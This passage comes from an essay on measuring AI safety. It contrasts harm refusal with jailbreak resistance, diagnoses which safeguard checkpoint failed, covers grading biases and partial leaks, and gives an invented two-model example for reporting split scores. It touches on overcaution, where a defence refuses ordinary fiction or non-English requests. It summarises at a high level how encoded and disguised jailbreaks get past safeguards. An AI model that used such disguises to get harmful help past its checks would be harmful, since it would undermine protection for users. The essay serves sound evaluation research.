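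In a third condition, the model received the instructions that normally accompany encoded text, but the text itself was left readable. These instructions accounted for most of the lost harm gap in two of the four models, and the altered characters accounted for most of it in another. So a poor result on encoded requests can come from the accompanying instructions rather than the encoding itself.

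These models were small, and the main comparison used only one encoding. With a second encoding, based on a mathematical typeface, the remaining gap was 18 points for Llama and 77 points for Qwen. The size of the loss therefore depends on both the model and the encoding.

A model is arguably right to refuse encoded text, since few people have an honest reason to send it. Zhang and colleagues take no position on this and argue only that a test should distinguish the two behaviours. The argument for refusal doesn't extend to most other disguises. People write fiction, ask historical questions and use Yoruba for ordinary reasons, so a defence that refuses everything in those forms would do real damage. Chowdhury and colleagues had to write harmless counterparts to find that their edits mostly increased refusal in general.

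Adding such prompts roughly doubles the number of model calls. Writing them is harder, because each harmless request must be close in subject to the harmful ones. Otherwise it would only test whether the model recognises the subject. Existing work can be reused. One earlier benchmark had already put harmless text through ten ciphers, but only to check whether models could decode it, and it would have needed only to count the refusals as well.

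### Finding the part that failed

Evaluators could also report where a defence failed. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) proposes dividing safety mechanisms into four checkpoints, two for the user's input and two for the output. In each pair, one checks for literal signs of harm, such as keywords, and the other checks intent.

The study used 13 attack techniques, each designed to target one checkpoint, in 3,312 tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025. Its weighted attack success rate combines scores on four levels and gives partial credit for partial leaks. The rate was 13% for attacks aimed at the literal input checkpoint and between 72% and 79% for those aimed at the two output checkpoints.

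A developer would learn more from the results than from an overall success rate. Like the linked-stages view, the four checkpoints distinguish a failure to detect harm from a failure to act on it. But the checkpoints describe a whole commercial service, which may include separate filters, while the linked stages are inside the model.

It is also hard to tell from the attack alone which checkpoint failed. A harmful reply reaches the user only if every checkpoint lets it through, so if attacks aimed at the output checks succeed at least 72% of the time, the input checks must also have let at least 72% of them through. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju assign each failure to a checkpoint based on how they designed the attack, without observing the checkpoint, so their results are better evidence of which types of attack work than of which component to repair.

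An evaluator with more access can test a model with some of its safeguards switched off. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested OpenAI's model in several configurations for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One had the full production safeguards, and another had the external biological classifiers disabled, so the only remaining safeguard was the model's own training.

On one test of harmful requests, an early version without the classifiers rarely refused, while every version with production safeguards always refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. A score for the whole service would have been the same before and after the update, so it would not have shown that the service initially relied almost entirely on its classifiers for that task.

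This is the most convincing way to locate a failure, but it depends on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI gave SecureBio access about three weeks before the release. Outside researchers can run similar tests on open models at any time, but with closed models they usually have to infer the parts from the replies.

### What the judge counts

Two targets can also seem separate or linked because of how evaluators score the replies. Suppose a model declines in unusual words. A program that looks for stock phrases will miss the refusal, while a judge that looks for harmful content will find none. If a researcher uses the first method for plain requests and the second for jailbreaks, the model will seem bad at refusing and good at resisting attacks, although it did the same thing both times. Scoring methods may have helped produce the factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found in their eight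 benchmarks.

Using a single judge for every evaluation can make separate properties look like one. If the judge only rates whether replies are "harmful", it may give the same score to an abusive but useless answer and a polite but dangerous one. Toxicity and harmful help would then rise and fall together in the scores because the judge did not rate them separately.

Replies that both refuse and help are particularly hard to grade. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 on harmful requests, and most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, it declined to give an injection dose and then described how to make injecting safer. A grader that counts refusal phrases would probably record a refusal. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted many such replies as failures because of their practical detail, even when they discouraged drug use. Some public health workers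 would presumably consider the same advice good.

StrongREJECT's formula can also hide partial help. If a reply partly refuses and partly complies, and the harmful part scores 0.6 for being specific and 0.8 for being convincing, the total is 0.7 when the judge labels the reply as not a refusal and zero when it labels it as a refusal.

Giving credit for partial leaks solves this, but the result then depends on the weights. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju report an overall success rate of 22.6% when they count only full successes and 52.7% with their weighting. If every partial leak had a weight of 0.5, about 60% of replies would have to be partial leaks to produce that increase. With a weight of 0.8, about 38% would. Publishing the share of replies at each level would let readers apply their own weights.

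Some judges are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues found that their yes-or-no jailbreak judge reported successful jailbreaks in 61% to 70% of replies to harmless prompts that contained no attack, so they reported only refusal rates. Running a judge on harmless prompts is an easy way to catch this kind of fault, and a paired test needs those prompts anyway.

Labelling refusals, harmful help and incoherent replies separately would also keep evaluators from counting every reply that isn't a refusal as harmful. In the persona experiment by Zhong and Li, the refusal rate alone would have made the steered Llama look far more dangerous than it was, because many of the replies in which it didn't refuse were not harmful. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Mistral refused every request written in the mathematical typeface, but a separate test showed that it could not read the text. Evaluators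 should therefore check that a model understands a disguised request before they credit it with resisting the attack.

The format of a question can also affect the result. A test that accepts only "A", "B" or "C" leaves no room for a refusal unless declining is one of the options. A model that would refuse in conversation may then choose an answer, and the researcher may record a harmful preference that users would never see. In yes-or-no tests, a model's general tendency to say "Yes" can affect the score, as it may have done in *More RLHF, More Trust?*.

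Finally, evaluators have to make the same number of attempts with plain and disguised requests. Comparing one attempt at a plain request with the best of 50 attempts at a disguised one would show a large gap between refusal and jailbreak resistance even if the disguise did nothing, as Chouldechova and colleagues' results from repeating plain requests suggest.

### Two models with the same average

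An invented example shows how much the choice of report can change what a reader learns. Models A and B take the same test, and the figures are the percentages of their replies that meet each standard.

| Standard | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Civil replies to harmless questions | 99 | 70 |
| Harmful help withheld, plain request | 98 | 92 |
| Harmful help withheld, disguised request | 55 | 90 |
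| Average | 84 | 84 |

A report that gives only the average would make the models look equally safe. Dividing the results by topic might not show how they differ. If the test covered weapons, fraud and drugs in equal parts, and each model behaved the same way on every topic, both models would score 84 on all three.

Reporting the three targets separately shows that model A is polite but easy to jailbreak, and that model B is often rude but seems hard to jailbreak. A company that needs an assistant for customer complaints would have good reason to avoid B, while one whose product might attract determined attackers would worry more about A.

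But the evaluators have not yet tried harmless requests in the same disguise, or separated refusals from incoherent replies. The next table adds both.

| Disguised request | Refused | Answered | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, harmful | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Model A, harmless | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| Model B, harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Model B, harmless | 38 | 12 | 50 |

When requests are disguised, model A's harm gap is 50 points and model B's is 2. Model A often answers harmful requests, but it still refuses many of them and answers nearly all the harmless ones. Model B treats harmful and harmless requests almost identically, and it produces nonsense half the time.

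Model B's apparent resistance might therefore weaken as the model becomes more capable. One in five of its coherent replies to disguised harmful requests gives harmful help. If its next version understood every disguised request but otherwise behaved the same way, it would give harmful help in response to 20% of them instead of 10%. A developer who had looked only at the three separate scores would be puzzled by the drop in resistance, because the safety training had not changed.

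Model A is still more dangerous than Model B today, because it gives harmful help 45% of the time under attack. But the developer can see from the additional columns that A needs a stronger connection between recognizing harmful requests and refusing them, and that B first needs to be tested with disguised requests it can understand.

### The case for a single score

A single score still has advantages. Buyers and regulators can understand it without knowing the difference between harm refusal and jailbreak resistance. Because the evaluator can pool all the prompts, a precise result also requires fewer of them.

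A single combined score also makes selective reporting harder, provided that someone other than the developer fixes the test and the formula in advance. A developer with many separate scores can put the best ones in the announcement. If a new model is no safer than the old one on any of 20 independent measures, and each measure has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

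Detailed reports are also hard to compare. Anthropic warns against comparing its multi-turn scores across topics because each topic has its own grading rules. It replaced its test for influence operations from one card to the next, and it notes that older models' results can differ from those in earlier cards because it updates the evaluations. These changes may well improve the tests, but they leave readers no simple way to tell whether models are becoming safer over time, which a fixed score from an outside body could show.

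Petrova and Burden found a general factor, which gives some statistical support to using a single score as well. A single score for the behaviours they tested would lose a lot of information, but it would still have some meaning.

The problem comes mostly from averaging, which lets low toxicity offset weak jailbreak resistance even though it does not help people harmed by a successful attack. A single score could instead be the lowest of the component scores. In the first table of the invented example, this would give model A 55 and model B 70, distinguishing them. However, the lowest score is more sensitive to chance than an average, and it would still credit model B with resisting attacks that it merely failed to understand.

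An evaluation can also report a fixed headline score alongside the full table. The score would let outsiders compare models and make it harder for developers to pick flattering results. Developers would need the table to decide what to train next. Publishing the individual replies and labels, with dangerous details removed, would take little extra work and would let other researchers check whether the table's divisions make sense.
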